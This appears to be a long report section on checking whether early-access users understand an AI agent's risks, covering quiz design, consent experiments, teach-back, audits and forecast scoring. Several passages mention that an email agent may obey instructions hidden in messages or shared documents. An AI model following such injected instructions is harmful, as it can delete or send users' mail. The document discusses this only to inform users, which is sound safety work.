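Nearly all blind guessers fail when each question has four options, while about one in nine pass when the questions are true/false. Four options have this advantage only if people find all of them believable. If two are obviously wrong, guessers choose between the other two, and their chance of passing rises to 10.9%, the same as with true/false questions.

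Retakes make it easier to pass by guessing. If a guesser has five independent attempts at the true/false quiz, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − (57/64)⁵, or about 44%. With four options per question, it is about 2.3%.

Real applicants almost always know something. Someone who can answer three of the questions from common sense needs only two of the other three to pass. A person who guesses those three will pass 15.6% of the time if each question has four options, and 50% of the time if the questions are true/false. The share of people who pass without understanding the risks will therefore be much higher than the figure for blind guessing, and the difference depends largely on how many easy questions remain after the pilot.

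### Pass marks and critical items

A pass mark of five out of six does not by itself show that people who reach it understand the risks. Cetnar and colleagues report that the developers of the Force Concept Inventory, a well-known physics test, treated 80% as the mark of a "Newtonian thinker" and 60% as a baseline for sufficient understanding. They add that education researchers advise against such cut-offs unless someone has validated them against an adequate standard. They also strongly advise against using concept inventories to grade individuals, which is roughly what a gate does. A developer can borrow their way of writing questions, but would have to justify the pass mark separately. One way is to interview people from the pilot at length, judge who understands the risks, and see which mark best separates them from the rest.

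A total score also doesn't show which question a person got wrong. With a pass mark of five, an applicant can miss the only question about hidden instructions and still get an agent that reads their email. A developer can make some questions critical, so that anyone who misses one fails regardless of their total. The FDA has a similar rule for labels, which typically have to meet a target for each primary message, set according to its medical importance. But the FDA judges a label by many people's answers, so one person's mistake matters little, whereas a mistake on a critical question could keep an applicant from getting access.

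If someone who understands the risks answers each question correctly 95% of the time, they will get at least five out of six right, and pass, about 97% of the time. Making one question critical, so that anyone who gets it wrong fails, lowers this to 93%, and making two critical lowers it to 89%. If all six are critical, more than a quarter of the people who understand the risks will fail. A developer should therefore reserve critical questions for one or two mistakes that could do serious harm, and should ask about each mistake more than once to separate slips from real misunderstandings. Critical questions do little to prevent passing by guesswork. With four options per question, making one question critical lowers a blind guesser's chance of passing only from 0.46% to 0.39%.

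### What a pass is worth

Developers want to know how likely it is that an applicant who passes the quiz understands the risks. That depends on both the quiz and the share of applicants who understood the risks beforehand. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of applicants understand the risks, that 90% of those people pass, and that 20% of everyone else passes too. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants.

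| Attempts allowed | Passes among the 300 who understand | Passes among the 700 who do not | Share of those who pass who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| Two | 297 | 252 | 54% |
| Five | 300 | 471 | 39% |

The single attempt is useful because 66% of those admitted understand the risks, compared with 30% of applicants. But about a third of the people who pass, 140 in all, still do not understand the risks, so a pass does not prove understanding.

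One retake without teaching lets in 27 more people who understand and 112 more who do not. With unlimited attempts, everyone who kept trying would pass, and the share of people passing who understand would fall back to the original 30%. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is unlikely to be quite true. A person with a firm misconception may give the same wrong answer again, while one who remembers the questions may pass by changing a few answers. Teaching between attempts would also change the result by helping more people understand. Experiments on medical consent have measured how much scores improve when people try again.

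The quickest way to make a pass better evidence of understanding is to stop people who do not understand from passing. If the quiz passed 5% of them instead of 20%, 89% of those who passed on a single attempt would understand, up from 66%. Passing everyone who does understand, with no other change, would raise the figure only to 68%. It is therefore worth spending time on writing plausible wrong answers and removing questions that people can answer without reading the material.

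A developer would have to estimate these inputs from its own pilot, and small pilots produce only rough estimates. If 27 of 30 people who understood the risks passed, the observed rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%.

### Leaked answers and borrowed ones

Popular programmes attract people who share tips, so a fixed set of six questions will not stay secret for long. The usual defence is a bank of questions. Cetnar and colleagues pass on advice to write five questions for each concept, or 30 for six facts. If the software then picks one question per fact at random, there are 15,625 possible quizzes. A question bank also makes retakes more informative, because applicants meet the same fact in a different situation. The versions need to be about equally difficult, though, or some applicants will fail through bad luck.

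A question bank slows leaks, but answers can still get out. An applicant who understands nothing and guesses every answer from four options has a 0.46% chance of passing. If they have seen the answers to half the questions in the bank and guess the rest, their chance rises to about 27%.

Cetnar and colleagues recommend withholding the questions, answers and results from students wherever possible, to protect the test. An access programme cannot follow this advice fully, because applicants who never learn what they got wrong may keep the misconception. As a compromise, it can explain the fact an applicant missed without releasing the question, then test that fact again with a different question.

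Applicants can also have an AI answer for them. People who want early access to an AI system are more likely than most to have another one open, and an assistant given the developer's documentation should easily answer six multiple-choice questions. Some browser agents can fill in the form themselves. Bogucka and colleagues disabled pasting in their survey to encourage original answers, and included attention checks such as an instruction to select "Blue" as a favourite colour. Blocking pasting makes it less convenient to copy a written answer, but it doesn't stop someone from photographing a multiple-choice question or reading it aloud to an assistant. An AI can also follow the instruction to select "Blue".

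With the single attempt in the table, if a quarter of the people who do not understand use an AI that always passes, the overall pass rate among people who do not understand doubles from 20% to 40%. The share of passers who understand falls from 66% to 49%. More plausible wrong answers would not help, because they would not mislead the AI as they would a confused person.

A developer might sensibly let users search the documentation during the quiz, since they may learn the right setting along the way and will be able to look it up again later. The quiz can then rely on scenario items, which require people to apply what they find. But someone who gives the whole quiz to an AI assistant need not read the questions or the answers, so a pass in an unsupervised online quiz shows only that the applicant could obtain the right answers. Supervision would make it harder to use an assistant this way,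 but few developers could supervise thousands of remote applicants.

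## What experiments on consent show

Those calculations used invented pass rates. Measured rates come mostly from privacy research and medicine, where researchers have asked people what they understood around the time they agreed to something. Little of this work concerns AI and none concerns early access, so the figures below describe how parents handle privacy policies and patients handle consent forms. Someone about to give an AI agent access to their inbox might read more or less carefully than either group.

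### A quiz on a privacy policy

The closest thing to a trial of a gate is an experiment on a children's learning app, reported in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the idea that whoever asks for consent should be able to show that the person understood the most important terms, not just that they agreed. The experiment used a six-question quiz with a pass mark of five, like the invented quiz in the previous section.

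The 293 participants were US parents of children aged 3 to 8. After imagining that their child wanted to use the app, they read its privacy policy and decided whether to allow it. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned each parent to one of six designs. Everyone had to scroll through the full policy, but some versions highlighted the key passages, added short explanations beside them, or split the text into six sections that each stayed on screen for at least five seconds. One group read the plain text and then seven slides restating the main terms in simple language, also with a five-second minimum. Nobody could go back to the policy during the quiz.

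In three designs, people who failed the quiz saw which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the material and retook the same quiz. Those who failed again could not consent. In the other three designs, people took the quiz once, saw the correct answers to any questions they had missed, and could consent whatever their score.

| Design | Median time on the policy | Passed first time | Passed on the retake |
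|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 8 of 46 (17.4%) | No retake |
| Highlighted | 8 seconds | 9 of 47 (19.1%) | No retake |
| Highlighted, with explanations | 39 seconds | 10 of 48 (20.8%) | 7 of 38 (18.4%) |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 70 seconds, including the slides | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) |
| Highlighted, in timed sections | 55 seconds | 15 of 49 (30.6%) | No retake |
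| Highlighted, in timed sections, with explanations | 51 seconds | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 16 of 47 (34.0%) |

Altogether, 70 of the 293 parents passed at the first attempt, or 24%.

The difference between the slides (41.7%) and plain text (17.4%) was not statistically significant after Ma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The only significant difference left was between the slides and the timed sections with explanations. Average scores ranged from 52% to 63% and did not differ significantly across the six designs. The slides may well help, since people who got them saw the key terms twice, but groups of about 50 are too small to be sure. In the last two rows of the table, the timed sections with explanations had half the pass rate of those without. The extra text may have distracted people, but chance could also produce a gap like that, so it is risky to read too much into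 any one percentage.

The slides took little extra time. People who saw them spent a median of 152 seconds on the policy and quiz together, compared with 122 seconds for people who saw plain text. But a larger share of the slide group said the time felt like a burden (31.2%, compared with 17.4%).

Half of the plain-text group left the policy within about ten seconds, which is too short to read its more than one thousand words. Yet the group answered 52% of the questions correctly on average, while blind guessing would have given about a quarter. This suggests that common sense was enough to answer much of the quiz.

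The results for individual questions support this. Across all designs, 78.2% of parents knew how to have their child's data deleted. The right answer was to log in or contact the company, and the wrong ones included clearing the browser history. Only 32.4% knew that an outside party, not a court, would make a binding decision in any dispute. This was the hardest question in every group, and the score was barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A check most needs to cover terms like this one, which parents could not easily have worked out for themselves.

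### Trying again

Of the 113 people who took the quiz a second time, 75 raised their score, but only 29 passed.

Even the improvement is hard to interpret, because the questions were the same and people knew which ones they had missed. On a four-option question, someone who ruled out their earlier answer and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time. Retakers corrected 45% to 52% of their mistakes, depending on the design, so they probably learned something as well. But in every design they also changed at least about one in five of their correct answers to wrong ones, although the software had just shown them where their mistakes were. A parent who knew the answer would have had no reason to change it, so many of the correct first answers were probably guesses.

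People who reviewed the timed sections with explanations did best on the retake. They spent a median of 80 seconds on the second review, well over the 30 seconds the software enforced. Those who reviewed an untimed page with the same kind of explanations spent 8.5 seconds, and about half as many of them passed. Ma and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive because the comparison included only people who had already failed. Still, people who skimmed the policy once may well have skimmed it again when nothing slowed them down. The question about disputes was the hardest to correct, and 68.5% of the retakers who missed it the first time missed it again.

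Of the 151 people in the designs with a gate, 67 reached the pass mark within two attempts, and the other 84 were not allowed to consent. A real programme with these results would have excluded 56% of its applicants.

### Agreement and understanding

In the designs without a gate, 107 of the 110 people who scored below the pass mark agreed to the policy (97.3%), as did 31 of the 32 who reached it (96.9%). A developer with only the list of people who agreed could not have told which of them had passed.

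Some of the 107 may have understood what they agreed to. They had just seen the correct answers, so they could have learned the terms then and found them acceptable. The terms were also fairly ordinary for a children's app. The click to agree looked the same whatever a person's score, and the result is better evidence of that than of what people were thinking when they clicked.

Asking people whether they understood was not much more useful. Across the six designs, 85.4% said they understood the app's privacy terms. In the plain-text group, 81.5% said so, but only 17.4% had passed. The parents answered this question at the end of the session, so some may have learned the terms from the feedback by then, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

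The experiment has other limits. The decision was hypothetical, because Ma and colleagues had recruited the parents to give feedback on an app that their children would not use. The parents therefore had nothing at stake and little reason to read the policy. The quiz came straight after the policy and mostly tested whether they recognised its terms, so it doesn't show whether they would remember them a week later or could apply them.

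Of the 1,207 people who began, 914 did not finish, and the analysis excludes them. Most left near the beginning, but if some gave up because of the slower designs, the results understate how much those designs annoy people. This matters to an access programme because impatient applicants would either leave or look for a way round the check.

Every design that required people to pass a test to get access also let them retake it, and no other design offered a retake. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the prospect of losing access makes people read more carefully. A developer could find out by giving some applicants a retake that does not affect their access.

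### A chatbot in place of a form

Before this experiment, several researchers had tried to improve understanding by changing how the information is presented. In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a chatbot called Rumi that went through a consent form section by section, invited questions and asked for consent at the end. They randomly assigned 238 people in the US who were about to take a survey on social media to either Rumi or an ordinary online form with the same content.

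People who used Rumi answered 61% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 46% for the form. Some questions asked what to do in a given situation, such as after a data breach, so they came closer to testing whether people could apply the information than most of the questions about the children's app did. But people who used Rumi also spent an average of 7.75 minutes on the consent process, compared with 1.24 minutes for the form. Because the experiment tested the chatbot as a whole, it cannot show how much of the difference in scores came from the conversation and how much from the extra time with the text. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the time and effort involved.

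Rumi now looks dated because it followed a script and took its answers from a database that the researchers had checked by hand. The language model GPT-3 only suggested alternative wordings. Xiao and colleagues chose this approach because a system that composed its own replies might give false answers about the consent form. Rumi still answered 389 of the 449 questions that participants asked. A current assistant could hold a far more natural conversation, but a developer would still have to make sure that it described the risks correctly, particularly if the assistant were the product under test.

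### How medical researchers measure understanding

Medical researchers have tested comprehension for longer, with more at stake, and have standard instruments for it. One is the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), written for cancer trials. One part tests what participants know about their trial. In another, participants rate their own understanding, so researchers can compare the two.

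The knowledge part consists of statements, such as that all the treatments in the trial are standard, and people answer that they agree, disagree or are unsure. *Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures* describes a Japanese version in which a correct answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the score is the average over 16 items. The correct answer to four of the items is "disagree", so people who agree with everything can't get a full score.

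Giving half marks for "unsure" makes sense in a survey, but an access programme should look at those answers separately. Someone who is unsure about every item scores 50, and so does someone who gets half of them right and half wrong. The unsure user may stop and look something up before letting an agent delete files, while the user with wrong answers will go ahead on a false belief. "Unsure" also means only that the person does not know, so a quiz about unmeasured failures would need a separate "nobody knows yet" option.

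The other main instrument is an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites Dunn's review of 23 instruments, which found the strongest empirical support for this tool and its counterpart for treatment decisions. The interviewer explains the study and then asks about it. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* explains that the questions cover four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating what taking part would mean for oneself, reasoning with the information, and expressing a choice. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points. The version used in that paper had thirteen questions on understanding, for a maximum of 26 points.

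The separate score for appreciation is the part most worth copying. It could show whether a user who knows that an email agent may obey a stranger's message also realises that their own inbox contains password-reset links. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* reports that the manual for the treatment version sets neither a total score nor a threshold for competence, although other researchers have proposed cut-offs. An access programme that admits only users who pass a test needs a threshold, but it could set a separate one for each ability.

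However, the tool is meant to judge whether people are capable of making the decision at all, and researchers have tested it particularly with people who have conditions such as dementia and schizophrenia. A low score from a healthy software user would more likely mean that they had not read the page. The interviews are also slow. In *because I am something special*, they took 35 to 60 minutes with the children, adolescents and parents, which would be practical for a trial with 20 invited testers but impractical for one with 20,000.

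*Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, a randomised trial of a digital decision aid for people with intellectual disabilities, automated part of the interview by measuring understanding with thirteen multiple-choice questions. Anyone who answered wrongly went back to the relevant information and tried that question again. A correct answer earned two points at the first attempt and one at the second. This scoring is more informative than a simple pass because it separates what people knew after one reading from what they got right only after correction. It has the same weakness as the parents' retake, which is that people answer the same question again.

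The trial used this quiz to measure its outcome, not as the treatment, so it does not show whether quizzing people improves their understanding. Xiao and colleagues describe testing people before they sign as an effective way to improve consent, but they also cite two reviews, covering more than 70 studies, in which attempts to improve consent forms generally had limited effects. A developer therefore has some reason to expect a quiz with feedback to teach users something, but little basis for predicting how much.

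### What trial participants understand

Participants in clinical trials understand some parts of informed consent better than others. In *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. They estimated that 75.8% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, 74.7% understood the nature of the study, and 74.7% understood that taking part was voluntary. Fewer understood the risks and side effects. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, which summarises the same review, lists these among the topics that 60% to 70% of participants understood, along with confidentiality and the purpose of the study.

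Each of these percentages covers one topic, so the share of people who understood every topic must be lower. If 75% of participants understood each of four topics, and their answers were unrelated, only 32% would understand all four. In practice, people who know one fact are more likely to know the others, so the true figure would be between 32% and 75%. A gate that requires users to understand every important fact can therefore fail many more people than the single-topic results suggest.

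Other summaries report less understanding. *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* cites a systematic review in which only about half of participants understood the components of consent in surgical and clinical trials. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, describe patients' understanding of the basic components as limited. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how understanding is tested. A person may tick the right box about side effects but be unable to explain them, so a study that uses checklists will tend to report more understanding than one that asks for explanations.

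Still, people do this badly even though a clinician has usually talked them through a decision about their own body. A developer who puts a page of warnings in front of a browser extension should not expect better results without trying much harder.

### Unknown risks in early trials

Participants in early medical trials are somewhat like early-access users, because both take part in tests meant partly to find out what goes wrong. In Phase I trials, which include the first tests of a drug in humans, researchers often raise the dose step by step and watch for toxic effects.

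In 1999 the developers of the QuIC began sending it to people who had joined cancer trials at three affiliated institutions in Boston within the previous two weeks, and 207 of 287 replied. Of the 50 respondents in phase I trials, 22 knew that their trial involved raising the dose to assess toxic effects. Across all the trials, 70% of respondents did not recognise that the treatment was unproven, and 63% did not recognise that taking part might carry additional risk. Yet 90% were satisfied with the consent process. Respondents' ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly (0.25) with what they knew.

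None of these figures directly measures whether people understand that a treatment may have side effects nobody has seen. A patient could know about the rising doses and still assume that the doctors have a complete list of possible side effects. But someone who does not realise that the treatment is unproven is unlikely to have thought about unforeseen harm, so the 70% figure is discouraging. The survey is old and covers one group of hospitals. The patients were also seriously ill, and many may have wanted to believe that the treatment would work. Early-access users have less reason for that kind of hope, though enthusiasm for a new product might have a similar but milder effect.

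The clinicians who had obtained the patients' consent were also given the QuIC. Of the 61 who replied, only 28 agreed that the main reason for clinical trials is to benefit future patients, which is the answer scored as correct. An access programme can find such disagreements with little effort by having its own engineers and support staff take the quiz before any applicant does. If they disagree about an answer, the developer should settle it or drop the question before withholding anyone's access because of it.

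### Consent forms for trials of AI

People can only understand what someone has told them. A few medical trials test AI systems, and *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao, Chau and colleagues, 2026) examined what the trials' consent forms disclose. The researchers searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, in June 2025 and found 114 trials that involved AI and had published a form.

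In 66 of the 114 forms (58%), the researchers did not disclose the type of AI or what it was for. The same information was missing from the registry for 34 trials (30%), so in many cases the researchers had described the AI in the registry but not in the form for participants.

The forms were no better on risks. Of the 114, 21 did not mention risks and 42 told participants that there were no additional ones. Only three mentioned operational or technical risks. That probably undercounts the forms that dealt with AI errors, because some researchers may have put the harm from a faulty prediction under clinical risks, which 21 forms covered. Three is still a very small number for trials of software. Only three of the trials were high-risk on the reviewers' scale, which may explain some of the brevity about risks, but not the failure to say what the AI was for.

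Participants could always withdraw, but 51 forms did not explain what would then happen to their data, and only four let them choose. The testers of Instinct who revoked its access to their email were also not told what would happen to their data.

Many of the forms were also hard to read. Su and colleagues checked whether each form had fewer than 15,000 characters (about ten minutes' reading) and scored below 13, the start of college level, on a readability index. Only 16 forms met both standards. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read than the rest. Thirteen forms included a visual aid, and just one of those explained what the AI did.

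Su and colleagues did not test whether participants understood anything. The published forms may differ from what people saw in the clinic, where a doctor may have explained more, and the sample covers only trials whose researchers made a form public. For a comprehension check, the omissions matter more than the reading scores, because a participant given one of the 66 forms could read it carefully and still be unable to answer a question about the AI's purpose.

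The review ends with a checklist of 15 minimum requirements, which four outside experts rated and broadly supported. One requirement is to acknowledge uncertainties and explain how the researchers will monitor them. Su and colleagues want consent forms to state what is unknown about the system, such as how well it works long-term or for other kinds of patients, and to promise updates if the AI changes during the trial. An access programme could copy these statements almost directly and then ask its users about them.

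## Asking users to explain and to predict

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so applicants only have to recognise it. A developer can learn more by asking applicants to explain the risks in their own words, or to predict how the system will do on tasks the applicants have not seen. An examiner has to spend time assessing the explanations, and the developer needs tasks on which it already knows what the system does to check the predictions.

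### A teach-back session

In teach-back, an examiner asks someone to explain information in their own words, corrects what they get wrong and asks again. Suppose an applicant for the email agent has read the risk information. An examiner from the developer's staff calls her and asks her to put the text away and tell an imaginary colleague what could go wrong with the agent and what to do about it. She says that scam emails might fool the agent, so she will be careful about what she opens.

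Her answer sounds sensible, but she evidently believes that an unopened email is harmless. A quiz would reveal this only if its writer had thought to include that belief as a wrong answer. The examiner explains that the agent may read a message whether or not she opens it, and asks her to explain the danger again. Because she could now repeat the correction, the examiner also asks her to predict what might happen in a new case, where she wants the agent to summarise a document that a client has shared.

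The examiner can score each idea from 0 to 2, as in the MacArthur interviews on medical research. The rubric below is invented. A missing or wrong idea scores 0.

| Idea | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where the danger comes from | Scam emails might fool the agent | The agent may follow instructions in anything it reads, including a shared document |
| What the agent could do | It could cause some kind of damage | It could delete or send email, because her settings allow it |
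| What she will do about it | Keep an eye on the agent | Turn off permissions she does not need and keep a backup |
| Misuse of access with no attacker involved | It might happen | It has happened, and nobody knows how often |

The applicant's first answer scores 1 out of 8. If she scores 7 after the corrections, the developer should keep both scores, since the first shows how well the written information worked. If access depends on the test, the developer would use the second score, but a high score is convincing only if she also handled the new case.

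Examiners will sometimes disagree about which answers deserve 2 points. Before any user loses access because of a low score, two examiners should score the same recordings separately and rewrite the parts of the rubric they interpreted differently.

### Teach-back in medicine

Clinicians and medical researchers have used teach-back for years, and the evidence for it is encouraging. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2017 study by Slater and colleagues, in which teach-back was associated with better memory of discharge instructions among emergency patients, regardless of age or education. It also cites a meta-analysis of ways to improve consent before surgery, in which interactive methods appeared to work best, particularly those with feedback or teach-back. However, few trials have tested teach-back itself in surgery,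 and remembering how to care for a wound is quite different from recognising a new danger in software.

Many clinicians don't use teach-back. In a 2021 survey cited in the same review, 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans. Research staff may also overestimate how thoroughly they check. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* found that 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, but most did so by asking whether the person had any questions. Only 35% reported using teach-back. Jenkins's earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that staff had not confirmed understanding in nearly 83% of them. The recordings involved different staff, so they don't prove that the 88% misjudged their own practice, but a developer should ask its examiners for recordings as well as their own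 accounts.

Inviting questions is a poor substitute because people who have misunderstood something usually don't know it. Some also keep quiet out of politeness or nerves. In another study that the evaluation cites, 40% of the clinical research participants interviewed had not felt able to ask questions.

Evidence from research consent also supports ending the session with a new case. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* tested people's understanding of a study with eleven factual questions and one that required an inference. Whether they had watched a video or read a form, people got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% answered the inferential one correctly. That single question may just have been badly written, but a gap this large is still a good reason not to stop once an applicant has repeated the facts.

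### Comprehension audits

An organisation that connects an agent to its customer records can do more damage than a person who connects one to their own inbox, so it may justify a longer examination. Bodkin and colleagues propose the most detailed design available, a set of comprehension audits for AI developers' own staff.

Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and study its code and records. They then give the people responsible short notice of a meeting, which lasts perhaps ninety minutes. Staff may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors prepare topics in advance and follow up on the answers they hear, which makes rehearsing less useful.

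They then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. One critical gap fails a piece of work. After a failure, the developer has to pause the release, including for internal use, of anything that depends on the work until the staff can show that they understand it. The whole unit can lose its authority to release after repeated failures. Staff can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Failing to hold the meeting in time has the same effect as failing it.

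A fictional case in the proposal shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader describes the design well and says that the ranking leaves out any test run that stops early. When asked to show where this happens, a colleague finds that the software gives unfinished runs a partial score and fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first because of these filled-in results, and nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails, but would probably have passed if asked only a fixed list of questions about the design.

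In a second fictional case, an engineer can name three possible causes of an odd result but does not know which is right. The auditors find fault with how she ruled out the problem, but they pass the team because she understands the work and recognises the error in her analysis when they probe it. An access programme should likewise accept an honest "I don't know" when it asks users how often an unmeasured failure happens. One limit of the method is that a team can pass an audit even though its conclusion is badly supported.

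### Auditing an organisation with early access

Bodkin and colleagues set three levels of required depth. The right-hand column of this table shows one way to adapt them for an organisation that uses an agent it did not build.

| Depth required | Developer's staff | Organisation with early access |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the process that produced it | What the agent can reach, who approves its actions, how to stop it and how to recover lost data |
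| Good familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Known failures, and which uses the developer has and has not tested |
| Limited | Model internals and the root causes of model behaviour | The same |

The bottom row needs no change, but other parts of the design do. The audits test what staff understood when they approved the work, so learning the material afterwards is a kind of cheating. In an access programme, users are supposed to study before the check. They may still forget what they learned, and a second meeting at short notice a month or two later would test for that.

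The audits also let a team answer collectively, provided that at least one person can deal with each important question. That is reasonable for design decisions, which the team has time to discuss, but an agent might start deleting customer records on Saturday night, when the only employee who knows how to stop it may be asleep. Everyone who runs the agent alone should therefore be able to answer the questions in the top row.

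When an organisation fails, the developer could restrict the agent instead of stopping it entirely. If the organisation cannot say how it would restore deleted files, for example, the developer can withhold permission to delete and leave the rest of the agent running. Somebody also has to choose the examiners, and a developer that wants customers has a reason to pass its customers, much as the proposal warns that outside auditors may go easy on a developer that pays them.

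Nobody has yet shown that the audits work. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rubrics as immature and call for a pilot of at least 22 audits. If one piece of work in ten would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²²). They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time. They want auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. They concede that if the pilot turned up few gaps, they would not know whether staff were well informed or the examination had missed what staff didn't know.

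### Scoring predictions

To test prediction, the developer shows users some new tasks, such as "find the three unpaid invoices in this inbox and draft a reminder for each". Users state the probability that the agent will succeed at each one. The developer then compares their answers with what the agent did, so no examiner has to grade them.

The usual measure is the Brier score. Each task's outcome counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

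Suppose that the agent succeeds on three tasks out of five. A user who says 0.9 every time scores

(3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 5 = 1.65 / 5 = 0.33.

A user who says 0.6 every time scores

(3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 5 = 1.2 / 5 = 0.24.

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so nearly all of the first user's score comes from the two failures. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives an expected score of about 0.33 for picking numbers between 0 and 1 at random. The user who kept saying 0.9 did no better than that.

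The user who said 0.6 was perfectly calibrated, since the agent succeeded 60% of the time. But she could have given that answer without reading the tasks, and she wouldn't know which two to keep away from the agent. A third user, who says 0.8 for the tasks that succeed and 0.3 for those that fail, scores 0.06. A developer should therefore compare each user with a forecaster who states only the average success rate. *rTaste* (2026) makes this comparison for AI research agents that forecast the results of experiments they had designed. A forecast based only on how often such results occurred scored 0.240, and the agents scored 0.192, so their forecasts contained some information beyond the average, but not much.

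The score also rewards honesty. If a user believes that the agent has probability q of succeeding and states p, the score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

This is lowest when p equals q, so she expects to do worse if she exaggerates in either direction. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used the rule to pay people who judged whether the cell in an image was a type called a blast. For each of 100 images, they stated a probability and then saw the right answer. In a later phase, their average Brier score determined their chance of winning $4. An access programme could use the same format with the agent's tasks in place of the cells, and users would learn from the feedback.

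A pass mark can weaken the incentive to predict honestly. Suppose users must score 0.18 or lower on five tasks, each with a 60% chance of success. A user who honestly predicts 0.6 for each task passes only if all five succeed, which happens 7.8% of the time. If she predicts 0.9, she also passes when four succeed, and her chance of passing rises to 34%. With 20 tasks, the chances fall to 0.4% and 5.1%. Five tasks are far too few for a pass/fail test, and even a longer test gives someone who expects to fail a reason to gamble.

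Rare failures are a bigger problem for the Brier score. If an agent succeeds 98% of the time, a user who always predicts a 98% chance of success can expect a score of 0.0196, and one who believes it never fails can expect 0.02. These scores are nearly identical, although the second user may see no need for a backup. The developer can include more tasks on which the agent fails, but must tell users, or they will reasonably expect the usual success rate. It should also report separately on tasks where a failure would be serious, because the score gives a clumsy summary and a deleted inbox the same weight.

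### How well people predict failures

People find it hard to guess where a language model will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that this is because reliability is uneven and users cannot see where the weak spots are. A model may answer one question correctly and a very similar one wrongly, with the same confidence. Knowing that it is right 90% of the time doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

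People who use an AI learn how accurate it is more slowly than they should. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used what appeared to be a single AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy differed between the three tasks. As people saw results, they changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. For example, if a run of failures should have cut someone's estimate from 90% to 70%, it would have cut it only to about 80%.

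Participants also carried their impressions from one kind of task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three or four points higher. This is sometimes reasonable, since a good model tends to be good at many things. But a user who has watched an email agent summarise messages perfectly for a week may trust it too readily when they first let it delete some. A prediction task should therefore cover each kind of action separately.

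People may also be too hopeful. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted its traits, such as how empathetic it would be. They overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. An applicant who has just set up an agent is in a similar position, because they are judging something they partly designed.

Earlier experiments may explain some of these mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 would solve problems from an international school maths test. The model got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on harder problems. As difficulty rose, their estimates fell about half as steeply as those of a second group, who were predicting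 another person's performance.

The way a developer presents the system can strengthen this habit. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a human or an AI and saw the result each time. Humans did better on the easy problems and the AI did better on the hard ones, so the best policy was to split the work. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants ended up assigning it every problem, compared with 15% when the same AI appeared as a plain "black box". An access programme that gives its agent a friendly name may therefore make its users worse at predicting what it will do.

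*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) similarly found that, after seeing an answer to one question, people were better at predicting whether a human would get another question right than whether a language model would. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged how likely GPT-3.5's answers were to be right, and those who rated themselves knowledgeable about the topic did little better than the others. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would have ranked the correct one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the others and 50% for guessing.

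These models are old, and today's users have had more practice. Some recent evidence is more hopeful. An exploratory analysis in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that whether an AI failed on easy or hard tasks made a difference mainly to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Applicants to an early access programme are probably not such people. *SciPredict* (2026) found that models predicting the results of scientific experiments did worse on questions that people had rated as difficult, and that those ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence. But the raters were judging the questions, not the models, and it is unclear whether their ratings would be as good a guide to how an agent performs on routine tasks.

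### Teaching people where a model fails

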